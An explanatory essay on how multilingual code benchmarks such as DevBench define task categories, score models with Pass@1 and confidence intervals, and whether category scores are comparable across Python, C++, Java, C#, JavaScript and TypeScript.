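# Adapting a code benchmark's task categories to several programming languages, and what the scores allow one to compare

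## What code benchmarks measure, and how they spread beyond Python

A code benchmark is a fixed collection of programming problems that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes software. Each problem comes with an automatic check, usually a set of short programs that run the model's code and compare the result with the correct one. AI companies publish the resulting percentages when they release a model, and software firms consult them when choosing one. Most early benchmarks covered only Python. Many newer ones cover six, eighteen or twenty languages and report a separate score for each, often divided into named task categories such as "API usage" (calling a software library's functions correctly) or "syntax completion".

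A code benchmark is made up of instances, each consisting of a prompt and the tests used to decide whether an answer is right. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) prints an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. The prompt contains the first line of a function, a description in English and a few sample inputs with their outputs. The function must take a list of whole numbers and return the largest negative number and the smallest positive one, with Python's empty value, `None`, in place of whichever is missing. Codex, a code model that OpenAI built in 2021, wrote an answer that separates the negatives from the positives correctly but crashes when the list has no negatives, because it tries to take the maximum of `None`. The instance has twelve tests. The answer passes one whose list includes −2 but fails two whose lists contain no negative numbers, and it counts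 as wrong because an answer must pass every test.

The prompt includes the sample inputs but not the twelve tests, which researchers therefore call hidden tests. A model with access to them might write code that only returns the expected values. A program called the harness sends the prompt, extracts the code from the reply, builds it if the language requires building, and runs the tests.

### Three task formats

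In the simplest format, the model writes a whole function from a description, as in the HumanEval example. It starts from a blank space and has to satisfy only the description.

In code completion, a model has to fill in what belongs at the programmer's cursor in the middle of a file. Each instance has a prefix, the code before the cursor, and often a suffix, the code after it. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) is a completion benchmark with 1,800 instances in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, C++ and C#. Its six task categories are based on records of how developers used a completion tool: API Usage, Code Purpose Understanding, Code2NL/NL2Code (translating between code and natural language), Low Context, Pattern Matching and Syntax Completion. Each combination of language and category, called a cell, has 50 instances.

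One of the C++ instances shows why the suffix, the code after the gap, matters. The cursor is inside a function, and the suffix calls a second function that has not been written yet. Eight of the nine models that Kumarappan and colleagues tested completed only the first function, so the program did not compile. Only GPT-5.5 also wrote the second.

In the third format, the model works as an agent, reading files, editing them and running commands in a loop until it stops. It starts with a bug report or feature request from a real project and a copy of the project's repository. The harness then runs tests from that project, including some that fail until the problem is fixed. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this type, has 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python repositories. SWE-bench Multilingual later collected separate tasks from projects in other languages.

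### From attempts to a score

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one attempt per instance gives a noisy picture. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval, therefore generated many answers to each problem and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers passes every test. If the model produces n answers and c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

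1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The fraction is the probability that k answers, drawn at random from the n, are all wrong. Averaging over the problems gives the score, pass@k. The choice of k matters a great deal: Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem, while a version with further training found at least one correct answer for 77.5% when it had a hundred.

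With k = 1 the formula becomes c/n, the share of attempts that succeed. This is Pass@1, which most cross-language comparisons use. DevBench uses five attempts per instance. In one JavaScript instance, the model must write a function that checks whether two pieces of data are equal. GPT-5.5 passed all five times, while DeepSeek V4 Pro passed only once because its code treated an empty list and an empty object as equal. The instance adds 1.0 to GPT-5.5's total and 0.2 to DeepSeek V4 Pro's, and each total is then divided by the number of instances.

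That average is still an estimate, since the instances are a sample of all the problems the benchmark's makers could have written. A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty. If a model gets one attempt at each of the 50 instances in a cell and solves 20, its pass rate is 40%. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 0.069. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.136, so the interval runs from roughly 26% to 54%. If somebody repeatedly wrote 50 new problems of the same kind and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's pass rate on an unlimited supply of such problems. With 300 instances, the number DevBench has per language, the same 40% has an interval of about 34.5% to 45.5%. Five attempts at each of 50 problems narrow the interval less than single attempts at 250 different problems would, because attempts at the same problem are not independent,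 and a model that fails a problem once tends to fail it again.

A ten-point gap between two cells of 50 can thus come solely from which problems ended up in each. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 672 code benchmarks and reports that 66.1% ran their evaluation only once.

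### Why Python came first

HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), released at about the same time, set the pattern for the field, and both used Python for practical reasons. OpenAI had trained Codex on 159 GB of Python files, filtered from 54 million public GitHub repositories, and Chen and colleagues wanted to know how well it wrote Python. They wrote HumanEval's 164 problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published exercises, which a model might have memorised. For MBPP, described in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) at Google recruited crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python. The crowdworkers wrote 974 problems, each with a short statement, a solution and three tests. MBPP included the three tests in the prompt, so the model could see the tests its code had to pass.

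Cassano and colleagues give two reasons why code benchmarks stayed in Python: machine-learning researchers know it, and it is the best-represented language in the data on which models train. They also point out that several models had by then trained on many languages, yet almost nobody had measured them outside Python, so programmers who worked in other languages could not judge whether these models would be useful to them. They therefore built MultiPL-E, which mechanically translates HumanEval and MBPP into 18 other languages. Others translated the problems by hand. According to *Web-Bench* (2025), HumanEval-X put HumanEval's problems into C++, Java, JavaScript and Go, and HumanEvalPack extended them to Rust and added code repair and code explanation.

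Python is still the most common language in code benchmarks. Cao and colleagues counted 409 benchmarks that include Python, 229 that include Java and 160 that include C++. Other languages are gaining coverage. Rust had only a few benchmarks before 2024, but gained 27 that year and 29 in 2025. The original problems have become too easy to separate strong models. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that success rates on HumanEval have risen from single digits to over 95%.

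### Idiom and ecosystem

Moving a problem from one language to another involves more than changing the spelling. Take a very small task: count how often each word occurs in a list. An experienced Python programmer would write

```python
from collections import Counter

def count_words(words):
    return Counter(words)
```

In Java, a common way is to turn the list into a stream and group it:

```java
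static Map<String, Long> countWords(List<String> words) {
    return words.stream().collect(
        Collectors.groupingBy(Function.identity(), Collectors.counting()));
}
```

And in Rust:

```rust
fn count_words(words: &[&str]) -> HashMap<String, usize> {
    let mut counts = HashMap::new();
    for w in words {
        *counts.entry(w.to_string()).or_insert(0) += 1;
    }
    counts
}
```

Each version is idiomatic, meaning that experienced users of the language prefer it although other ways also work. A plain loop that looks up each word and adds one to its total would be correct in all three languages. Python programmers would find it clumsy, but the Rust version is such a loop, with a shortcut for words not yet in the table. The three versions also require different knowledge. The Python version requires knowing that `Counter` exists. The Rust version requires deciding whether the table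 keeps its own copy of each word, as it does here, or points to the original, and the compiler rejects the program if the code handles this wrongly.

Hidden tests mostly don't measure whether code is idiomatic, because they check only what it does. In one of DevBench's Java instances, the model must turn text such as "helloWorld" into "hello-world". The reference answer builds the result one character at a time, while DeepSeek V4 Pro chained a series of text replacements. Both pass, although they share almost no wording and score only 0.124 on a similarity scale where identical texts score 1. Chen and colleagues chose tests over text comparison because wrong programs often resembled the reference answer more closely than correct ones did.

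Each language also has an ecosystem of libraries, a package manager, a compiler or interpreter, build tools and test frameworks. Suppose the words in the example arrive in a file in JSON, a common format for exchanging data. Python's standard library can read it, but a Java programmer would usually add an outside library such as Jackson, and a Rust programmer would fetch one called `serde_json` through Cargo, Rust's package manager. An instance that tests knowledge of a built-in module in Python now tests knowledge of a third-party library in the other two languages, and the harness must have that library installed. The languages also differ in when they catch errors. A type error on one line of a Rust or Java program prevents it from compiling, so no tests run, while Python reports the same error only when execution reaches that line.

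### Construct, score and validity

Specialists in psychological and educational testing distinguish a test's score from its construct, the ability the test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues apply this distinction to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones. The score is indirect evidence of the reasoning, and that evidence can be good or bad.

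A benchmark score can change even when a model's ability does not. Austin and colleagues edited some of their MBPP problems that were vague or had odd tests. On 100 problems that exist in both versions, the same kind of model scored 63% on the originals and 79% on the edited versions. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) kept HumanEval's problems unchanged but added many more tests. Nearly every model's score fell, and Pass@1 dropped by up to 19.3%, because faulty programs had passed the original tests.

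Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular conclusion from a score, so the same score can be valid for one use and a poor guide for another. A high Pass@1 on DevBench is reasonable evidence for somebody choosing a model to complete code in an editor. It is much weaker evidence about which model would make the better repository agent, and Kumarappan and colleagues warn against reading their DevBench scores as general coding ability outside the completion format. Of the 30 prominent code benchmarks that Cao and colleagues examined closely, a fifth did not specify which capability they were testing, which makes it hard to tell what conclusions their scores are meant to support.

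Comparing scores for a named category across languages also requires evidence that the category measures the same thing in each language. DevBench has an "API Usage" category in each of its six languages, but its Python problems draw on modules such as `inspect` and `weakref`, while its C++ problems draw on smart pointers and concurrency. If a model scored 45% in Python and 30% in C++, it might know C++ libraries less well than Python ones, or the C++ problems might be harder.

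A shared category name does not show that tasks in different languages measure the same ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, often agreed no better with one another than with benchmarks for a different capability. The labels may be loose, or strong models may just tend to be strong at everything, but either way a shared label was little guide to which benchmarks would rank models similarly. Using the same harness and Pass@1 formula in every cell does not help much either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which applies measurement theory to tests of AI safety, argues that using one procedure throughout is not enough to make measurements valid, and that using different procedures does not by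 itself make them invalid. Six different sets of API problems could therefore measure the same ability, but this would need to be demonstrated.

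## One set of task categories for several languages

Kumarappan and colleagues derived DevBench's six task categories from telemetry, the usage data that code-completion tools send back to their makers. They looked for kinds of coding work where the tools' suggestions often failed, and kept those that were common in most of the benchmark's six languages.

### From a billion completions to six categories

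The telemetry covers more than a billion completions, and the developers range from students to senior engineers. Each record includes the code on both sides of the cursor, the model's suggestion, and whether the developer accepted, edited or rejected it.

Kumarappan and colleagues drew 50,000 completions from these records, balanced across the six languages. Python and JavaScript make up about 55% of the telemetry, while C++ and C# make up 8–10% each, so a plain random draw would have contained far more Python than C++. The researchers also favoured completions that developers seldom accepted, or accepted and then changed heavily, because these show where models struggle. They used sampling weights to correct for this when estimating how common a problem was. If one type of completion was twice as likely to enter the sample, each example of it counted half as much.

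Three researchers then independently labelled 3,000 of these completions, 500 per language. Some labels describe the situation, such as specialised API usage or extending a pattern. Others describe what went wrong: an incorrect API call, a missing edge case, a misunderstood intent, a syntax error. To measure how well the three agreed, Kumarappan and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

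κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from random labelling. If chance alone would produce 20% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.74 means the labels matched about 79% of the time.

Next the team grouped labels that tended to occur together, which gave 8 to 12 candidate categories in each language, or 48 to 72 in total. They then reviewed the candidates with language specialists, merged those that seemed to require the same underlying skill, split those that mixed different skills, and ended up with six categories.

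The kappa of 0.74 is good evidence that the original labels did not depend on one person's judgement. It provides much less evidence about the merging, which combined a group of Python failures and a group of C++ failures into one category. Kumarappan and colleagues describe that step as iterative discussion and give no agreement figure for it. A different group of specialists might have merged the candidates differently.

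### What the six categories contain

In API Usage, a model must use specialised library functions correctly. One C# instance asks the model to take several slices of a list of numbers, such as the last three, with the operators `^`, which counts from the end, and `..`, which marks a range.

Code Purpose Understanding covers writing code that fits the business rules of the surrounding program. Suppose a class for bank accounts already has a withdrawal method, and the cursor is where a transfer method should go. A good completion reuses the withdrawal method and checks that the amount is positive and that the account holds enough money.

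Code2NL/NL2Code covers translation between code and natural language in both directions. In one Java instance, the model writes a method from a long comment, which specifies that the method must create only one copy of an object even when several parts of the program request it at once. The comments follow each language's own conventions, such as docstrings in Python and Javadoc in Java.

Low Context instances have only 10 to 20 lines of code in total. In one JavaScript example, the model gets just a comment and the first line of a function, and must build an object that makes the `in` operator check whether a number lies within a range.

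In Pattern Matching tasks, the prefix has two or three examples of a pattern, and the model has to extend it. This is unrelated to the feature called pattern matching in several languages. In one JavaScript instance, the prefix has two functions that cut a list or a text into separate chunks. The model has to write a function that returns overlapping windows, so copying the earlier loop unchanged gives the wrong answer.

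In Syntax Completion, a model must write complicated nested structures that follow the language's rules, with correct indentation, closed blocks and matching brackets. The instances cover nested control structures, complex language features, patterns that span several lines, and error handling.

These categories overlap, and Kumarappan and colleagues acknowledge that real programming tasks blend several skills.

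### Which failures the retention rule leaves out

To become a category, a candidate had to account for at least 5% of low-acceptance completions in at least four of the six languages. The team also had to be able to turn it into a self-contained instance that a model can solve from the prefix and suffix alone.

The 5% condition allows a category to be rare, or even absent, in two languages. For example, a type of failure that accounts for 8% of low-acceptance completions in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Java but only 1% in C++ and C# would qualify. C++ and C# would still each get the usual 50 instances, although their developers rarely have trouble with this type of failure. Kumarappan and colleagues chose equal numbers to make comparisons between languages statistically stronger. They give no prevalence figures by language, so a reader cannot tell which of the 36 category-language pairs,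 if any, fall below 5%.

The rule also discards problems peculiar to one or two languages. If a fifth of the rejected C++ suggestions failed because they mishandled memory, and this almost never happened in other languages, memory handling would not become a category. Memory problems can still appear in other categories, as they do in the C++ API problems on smart pointers, library objects that manage memory. But DevBench would then have no separate score for how well a model handles memory in C++, and a C++ team would probably want one.

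JavaScript and TypeScript count as two of the six languages, although TypeScript is essentially JavaScript with types. A failure common in web programming therefore counts twice. A failure common in Java, C# and C++ counts three times, which is still too few to qualify.

The estimates behind the 5% threshold are also rough. With 500 labelled completions in a language, 5% is 25 completions, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 7%. The true interval is probably wider, since only some of the 500 were low-acceptance completions and the sampling weights add noise. A category just above the threshold in four languages might have fallen below it with a different sample.

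Some compromise of this kind is hard to avoid, because requiring 5% in all six languages would have removed more categories, and requiring it in only one would have produced categories that make little sense in the others. But a shared list describes what the languages have in common better than it describes any one of them.

### Does the same name mean the same ability?

People who compare a model's "Syntax Completion" scores in two languages rely on an argument that they seldom spell out. It can be put like this:

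Premise 1: A category name refers to the same kind of coding work in every language.

Premise 2: That kind of work requires the same ability in every language.

Premise 3: The instances in each language measure that ability and little else.

Conclusion: A model's scores under that name measure the same ability in every language.

Even in API Usage, where Premise 1 looks safest because every language has libraries, the same small task would probably fall into different categories in C# and Python. The C# instance about slicing a list belongs to API Usage, which is defensible because the two operators rely on types in C#'s standard library. In Python, the last three elements of a list are `data[-3:]`, which most programmers would call basic syntax. Low Context has a similar problem, even though it is defined only by a number of lines. A traditional Java program uses at least four lines to open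 and close a class and its main method, so 12 lines of Java usually leave less room for useful hints than 12 lines of Python.

Syntax Completion is the hard case for premise 2. In Python, this category includes stacked decorators, the lines beginning with `@` that modify the function below them. A typical example, here using the web library Flask, would be:

```python
@app.route("/salaries")
@login_required
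def salaries():
    return render_template("salaries.html")
```

Python accepts the two decorators in either order, but if the lines are swapped, Flask registers the unprotected function and anybody can open the salaries page without logging in. To put them in the correct order, a model needs to account for Python applying decorators from the bottom up.

One of DevBench's C++ instances asks for a longer version of this:

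```cpp
template <typename T>
struct element_of<std::vector<T>> {
    using type = T;
};
```

This tells the compiler that the element type of a list of T is T. To write it, the model has to apply C++'s rules for matching types against templates, and a misplaced bracket stops the program from compiling.

A model that loses track of nested structures would do badly at both tasks, so one could defend the shared name by defining the ability broadly, for example as "keeping complex structures consistent". But a model may know Python's decorators very well and C++ templates hardly at all, and then a low C++ score would reflect missing knowledge of templates. A broader definition of the ability makes Premise 2 more plausible but makes the score less useful for finding out what a model needs to learn.

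The same C++ instance is a problem for premise 3. The code after the cursor already contains a finished template of the same form for text strings, so a model can succeed by imitating it, which is the skill Pattern Matching is supposed to test. The C++ instance in which only GPT-5.5 wrote the second function also belongs to Syntax Completion, but Kumarappan and colleagues attribute the other models' failures to a lack of "structural awareness", not a lack of syntactic knowledge. Their plan for C++ also lists template programming under Low Context, Pattern Matching and Syntax Completion.

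The argument works better for Code Purpose Understanding. In one JavaScript instance, a subscription can move only between certain states, such as from pending to active, and a helper function enforces this. The model has to write an `activate` method that uses the helper instead of changing the state directly. A translator could move this problem to Python or Java with little change in what the model has to work out. Language features can still matter, though. In a TypeScript instance about bank transfers, a type definition has one field for the status and another for the reason a transfer failed. Eight of the nine models put the reason in the status field. A Python version without type definitions would have to convey the rule another way, and models might find it easier or harder to notice.

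### What the correlations can and cannot tell us

These examples show how the argument could fail, but finding out how often it does requires data on how models' scores vary together. Kumarappan and colleagues calculated each category's Pass@1 for all 54 combinations of nine models and six languages, then the Spearman correlation between every pair of categories. This statistic compares two rankings and is 1 if they have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

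| | API Usage | Code2NL/NL2Code | Code Purpose | Low Context | Pattern Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2NL/NL2Code | 0.58 | | | | |
| Code Purpose | 0.16 | 0.38 | | | |
| Low Context | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.54 | | |
| Pattern Matching | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.58 | |
| Syntax Completion | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The 15 correlations between pairs of the six categories have a mean of 0.44. The weakest correlation, 0.16, is between API Usage and Code Purpose Understanding, which Kumarappan and colleagues explain by the difference between knowing libraries and reasoning about what code is for. The strongest, 0.74, is between Pattern Matching and Code Purpose Understanding. Principal component analysis of the table itself looks for the few combinations of scores that capture most of the variation, and two components explain about 73% of the variance. If the six categories were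 unrelated, two components would explain about a third.

So the six categories measure partly overlapping abilities. Some of the low correlations may come from noise, because API Usage scores vary less between models than Pattern Matching scores do, and 50 problems are too few to measure small differences reliably. But Code2NL/NL2Code scores vary even less and still correlate at 0.58 with API Usage, so noise probably doesn't explain all of the low correlations. Kumarappan and colleagues present the figures as a diagnostic, not as a formal model of the abilities behind the scores.

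None of this shows that the categories relate to one another in the same way in each language, because the analysis pools all six. Pooling can even create a correlation that exists in no single language. Take three invented models with these scores in two invented categories, X and Y:

| Model | X, language A | Y, language A | X, language B | Y, language B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 54 | 20 | 24 |
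| 2 | 52 | 52 | 22 | 22 |
| 3 | 54 | 50 | 24 | 20 |

Within each language, models that score higher on X score lower on Y, so the correlation is −1. Pooling all six points changes it to +0.54 because language B is harder for every model. A similar effect occurs in DevBench's data, where Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 0% in C# and therefore 0% in all six categories. Whatever the cause, that single point ranks last in every category and raises all 15 correlations.

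Nine models are too few to remedy this by calculating the table separately for each language and comparing the six results. With nine, a correlation of 0.44 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.85, so two languages could look very different by chance. With 53 models, the number Desai and colleagues used to compare benchmarks, the interval would be about 0.2 to 0.6, and somewhat wider in practice because models from the same company resemble one another.

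A more direct test would compare categories across languages. If "API Usage" means the same thing in Python and C++, models' API Usage scores in Python should predict their API Usage scores in C++ better than they predict their Syntax Completion scores in C++. If they don't, the label adds no information beyond the tendency of good models to score well in every category.

Specialists in educational testing would go further and use multi-group factor analysis. Factor analysis explains scores by a few unobserved abilities and estimates how strongly each category's score depends on each ability, a number called a loading. The multi-group version fits the data twice, once with the loadings forced to be equal in all languages and once with them free to differ. If the second fit is hardly any better, the categories have the same structure in every language. This is one part of measurement invariance,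 the condition that a test relates to an ability in the same way in every group that takes it. DevBench's problems and evaluation code are public, so the main obstacle to this analysis is the cost of running enough models.

### Labels added afterwards

Other benchmarks get their categories without telemetry. For AutoCodeBench, Tencent's set of 3,920 problems in 20 languages, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for 20 language-independent labels, such as "String & Text Processing" or "Memory Management & Performance". DeepSeek-V3 then assigned these labels to the problems, which had already been produced. Labels with less than 2% of the problems went into "Other", which left 14 categories.

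This has an advantage over DevBench's method, because nobody had to write a C++ problem to fit a category that C++ developers rarely meet. But the labels mostly name topics, and a shared topic is weaker evidence of a shared ability than a shared type of failure. Memory management in Python, for example, has little in common with memory management in C++. Like DevBench's retention rule, the 2% rule can also hide a category that is common in only one language. Two per cent of 3,920 is 78 problems, so a label with 75 problems, all of them in Rust, would be merged into "Other" even though it covered more than a third of the Rust problems.

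The cells are also small, averaging 14 problems across 14 categories and 20 languages. A score of 40% on 14 problems has a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 66%. Chou and colleagues had part of the benchmark checked by six annotators, who judged 87.6% of the problems valid. The annotators checked whether the tests matched the problem descriptions, but not whether the labels were right.

In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) describe how the software company JetBrains used a model to sort about 14,000 messages that developers had sent to a coding agent. The model sorted them into 16 task types, including bug fix, new feature, refactoring, planning and code review, which were developed from a list that JetBrains already used to analyse its own products. The classifier was instructed to consider what the developer wants done and disregard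 the programming language, so the same definitions apply to every language by design.

To test how much the labels depended on the classifier, Slinko and colleagues ran three models on the same 100 sessions. Pairs of models agreed on 73.7% to 79.2% of the labels, with a mean of 76.1%. These figures are not corrected for chance, so they are not directly comparable with DevBench's 0.74. Bug fixes were about 26% of the messages and new features about 19%. If the other 14 types shared the rest, random labelling in those proportions would produce agreement of perhaps 13–19%. Correcting for that gives a kappa of around 0.7, close to what DevBench's three human researchers achieved.

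Agreement between the classifiers does not establish their accuracy, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. Slinko and colleagues had no human-labelled messages to check against, and they describe the result only as a test of robustness. The figure also covers the whole sample, with no breakdown by programming language. If the classifiers agreed on 85% of requests about Python projects and only 65% of those about C++ projects, the C++ categories would contain more misplaced tasks, and a difference between two scores might come from how the tasks were sorted.

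Slinko and colleagues found that the mix of task types differed visibly between JetBrains users and three public collections of coding sessions, one of which consisted mostly of planning and requests to run things. They conclude that no single distribution is realistic for everyone. By the same reasoning, completion telemetry from another company might have given DevBench a different set of categories, or put different ones above the 5% line.

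## Choosing each language's version of a category

With the six categories fixed, Kumarappan and colleagues had to decide what each would contain in each language. A "Low Context" problem has to be written for a particular language, because the writer must pick a language feature, often a library, and a small scenario, and Python and C++ offer different ones. A category's adaptation to a language is the set of features, libraries and scenarios that represent it in that language.

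### DevBench's table of adaptations

Kumarappan and colleagues publish their choices in a table with a row for each category and a column for each language. Here are two rows from an earlier version of their paper, turned on their side and put in plainer words:

| Language | API Usage | Code Purpose Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Python | machine-learning and scientific libraries | iterators, generators, context managers |
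| C# | .NET Core, the web framework ASP.NET | queries on collections, asynchronous code |
| C++ | systems programming, graphics, hardware acceleration | iterators, algorithms, multithreading |
| Java | Java's standard library, enterprise frameworks | streams, collections, lambdas |
| JavaScript | browser functions, Node.js modules | closures, promises |
| TypeScript | same as JavaScript, with types | same as JavaScript, with type systems |

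A high API Usage score in Python would show that a model knows numerical libraries, while a high score in C++ would show that it can program close to the hardware. Code Purpose Understanding depends less on the language, but its C++ problems may involve multithreading, where several parts of a program run at once. A model could understand a rule about bank transfers and still fail the problem because it mishandled the threads.

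The way a category is adapted to a language can change while its name stays the same. The `inspect` and `weakref` modules and the C++ smart pointers in the current version's API problems are all in standard libraries, whereas machine-learning and graphics code mostly depends on outside libraries. A model's "API Usage" score could therefore differ between the two versions even if the model had not changed.

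Low Context shows how far apart the features can be. In Python, the current version uses decorators. In C++, it uses RAII and move semantics. RAII, short for "resource acquisition is initialization", ties a resource such as a file or a lock to a variable, and the program releases the resource when the variable goes out of use:

```cpp
{
    std::lock_guard<std::mutex> guard(account_lock);
    balance -= amount;
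}   // the lock opens here, even if an error occurred above
```

Move semantics lets a program transfer one object's contents to another instead of copying them. If a class owns an open file, its author has to make sure the old object no longer owns the file after the move. Otherwise both objects will try to close it.

For JavaScript, the table lists Proxy, an object that intercepts operations on another object. The `in` operator normally checks whether an object has a certain property, but a Proxy can give it a new meaning:

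```javascript
const between = (low, high) => new Proxy({}, {
  has: (target, key) => Number(key) >= low && Number(key) <= high
});

7 in between(1, 10);   // true
```

The TypeScript feature is the type guard, a function that checks a value and also informs the compiler of the result:

```typescript
function isText(x: unknown): x is string {
  return typeof x === "string";
}
```

After a successful call to `isText(x)`, the compiler lets the program treat `x` as text. If the return type were a plain `boolean`, the function would behave the same when run, but the compiler would reject code that relied on the check.

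There is a reasonable case for grouping these features, since each fits into 20 lines and an experienced user of the language would recognise it from a small hint. Translating one problem into every language would not work well either. The JavaScript problem would be trivial in Python, where `range` already supports `in`, and Java has no operator that a program can redefine in this way. But using a different feature in each language changes what the problem measures, as it did with decorators and templates in Syntax Completion.

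A research group that included language specialists chose the features through discussion. Kumarappan and colleagues state that the scenarios reflect their telemetry, but they publish no figures for how often developers use decorators, Proxy or move semantics, or how often completions involving each one fail. Readers therefore can't check whether Proxy is as common in JavaScript as decorators are in Python. It probably isn't, because Python web frameworks use decorators heavily and many JavaScript programmers never write a Proxy themselves.

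### From a prompt to 50 instances

A table entry such as "graphics" still has to be turned into test items. In the earlier version, Kumarappan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write them, and they published the full prompt for one cell, C++ API Usage.

GPT-4o was told to write instances that test "rare API usage", rotating through 21 domains that include fonts, cryptography, databases, compression, cloud services, graphical interfaces and hardware acceleration. An even rotation over 50 instances gives two or three per domain. The score therefore averages over many unrelated libraries and can't show which of them a model knows.

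To keep the problems difficult, the prompt also required GPT-4o to concentrate on less common functions, include old functions that still work, add edge cases where relevant, and write at least 50 to 60 lines of code before the cursor. The prompt ends with a checklist that includes avoiding the "prohibited trivial examples" and meeting all the "complexity validation criteria". It never lists those examples or criteria, so GPT-4o had to infer them.

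Another rule could make a problem easier. GPT-4o had to "mock" external dependencies, which means replacing an outside service or library with a small imitation. Suppose a problem concerns a cloud storage library, and the code before the cursor includes an imitation with a function called `upload(bucket, name, data)`. The model being tested can read the function's name and the order of its arguments there, so it needs careful reading more than knowledge of cloud storage.

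For the current version, Kumarappan and colleagues used three generator models instead of one. They started with 2,052 candidates, an average of 57 for each of the 36 cells, and kept 1,800. Two reviewers judged each instance and agreed with a kappa of 0.82, higher than the 0.74 for the telemetry labels.

In the earlier version, reviewers rated whether a completion would be useful to a developer, whether the code was realistic and fitted the category, and whether it was as complex as the telemetry suggested it should be. Of the rejections, 32% were for code that was too simple or too much like a textbook, 28% for too little complexity, 23% for unrealistic code and 17% for the wrong category.

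None of these criteria involves comparing one language with another. High agreement is good evidence that a C++ instance is a fair API problem for C++ programmers, but it is very weak evidence about whether that instance is as hard as the Python ones. To find that out, the researchers could have asked programmers fluent in both languages to solve problems from both cells and compared their times and success rates.

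### Two API tasks side by side

The C# instance about slicing a list requires code like this:

```csharp
int[] lastThree = numbers[^3..];
int[] withoutEnds = numbers[1..^1];
```

A C++ problem from the compression domain in the prompt might involve zlib, a widely used compression library:

```cpp
uLongf size = compressBound(text.size());
std::vector<Bytef> packed(size);
compress(packed.data(), &size,
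         reinterpret_cast<const Bytef*>(text.data()), text.size());
packed.resize(size);
```

The C# task requires knowing that `^1` means the last element and that a range excludes its end point. Much of this carries over from Python's slices. The C++ task requires knowledge specific to zlib. Before the call, `size` must hold the capacity of the output buffer, and zlib then overwrites it with the length of the compressed data. The program must then shrink the buffer to that length. In Python, `zlib.compress(data)` handles all of this.

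The mistakes also differ in how easily tests catch them. A wrong C# range gives the wrong numbers, which nearly any test would catch. If a C++ program omits the last line, the buffer keeps unused bytes at the end but still decompresses to the original text, so a test that only compresses and decompresses would accept the faulty program.

Both tasks require a model to recall and apply exact rules about a tool, so the shared category name makes some sense. The knowledge they require isn't comparable, though, and it's hard to guess which task is harder for a language model. The C++ task has more rules to remember, but programmers have been publishing code that uses zlib since the 1990s, while C# only gained these operators in 2019.

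Java makes the border of the category look even more arbitrary. In the earlier version of DevBench, one Java instance requires the model to return a user's name, or "Unknown User" if there is no such user:

```java
return userOpt.map(User::getName).orElse("Unknown User");
```

`map` and `orElse` are methods of `Optional`, a class in Java's standard library. Kumarappan and colleagues put the task under Syntax Completion, even though they describe it as requiring an understanding of the "Optional API". They count a pair of C# operators, by contrast, as library knowledge. Moving a single instance from one cell to another changes its share of the score by two percentage points, so a few debatable decisions like these could produce a noticeable gap between languages.

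### TypeScript as JavaScript with types

The TypeScript compiler removes types when it produces JavaScript, so it seems sensible to define the TypeScript API problems as the JavaScript ones with types added. The two languages also share libraries and runtimes, so a comparison between them should be less affected by other differences than one between Python and C++.

All nine models in the earlier version of the paper scored lower in TypeScript than in JavaScript. The gap ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Claude 4 Sonnet to 12.1 for GPT-4o and averaged about 7. Kumarappan and colleagues attribute TypeScript's difficulty to its complex type system and the need to keep types consistent throughout the code.

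That is plausible, but the TypeScript problems were also bigger. They averaged 58.7 lines before the cursor, against 41.7 in JavaScript, and their reference answers averaged 10.7 lines, against 6.7. They also had more branches and loops, with an average cyclomatic complexity (a count of the independent paths through a program) of 8.2 against 6.7. A model has more chances to make a mistake in an answer that is 60% longer, whether or not the language has types.

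The TypeScript and JavaScript problems have only the kind of library in common, although the table's wording may suggest that each TypeScript problem is a JavaScript problem with types added. Kumarappan and colleagues could have written real pairs by adding types to the code surrounding each JavaScript problem and keeping the tests. The difference between the two scores would then have measured fairly directly how much trouble the types cause.

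The TypeScript problems for Low Context and Syntax Completion are built on features such as interfaces and advanced types, and they have no JavaScript counterparts. An overall score gap between the two languages therefore combines the effect of adding types to ordinary code with the effect of testing different features.

### Behaviour, knowledge of a feature, and style

In one C# instance from the earlier version, the model has to divide a list into pages. The code before the cursor contains the class, its fields and the first line of a method that returns a sequence of pages. The reference answer uses `yield return`, which returns pages one at a time as the caller requests them.

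An answer to this problem can behave correctly by producing the right pages, show knowledge of a feature by using `yield return` properly, and show good style by using that feature because experienced C# programmers would prefer it here. Kumarappan and colleagues present the instance as a test of idiomatic C#, but a method that builds and returns a list of all the pages would also pass any test that only compares the pages.

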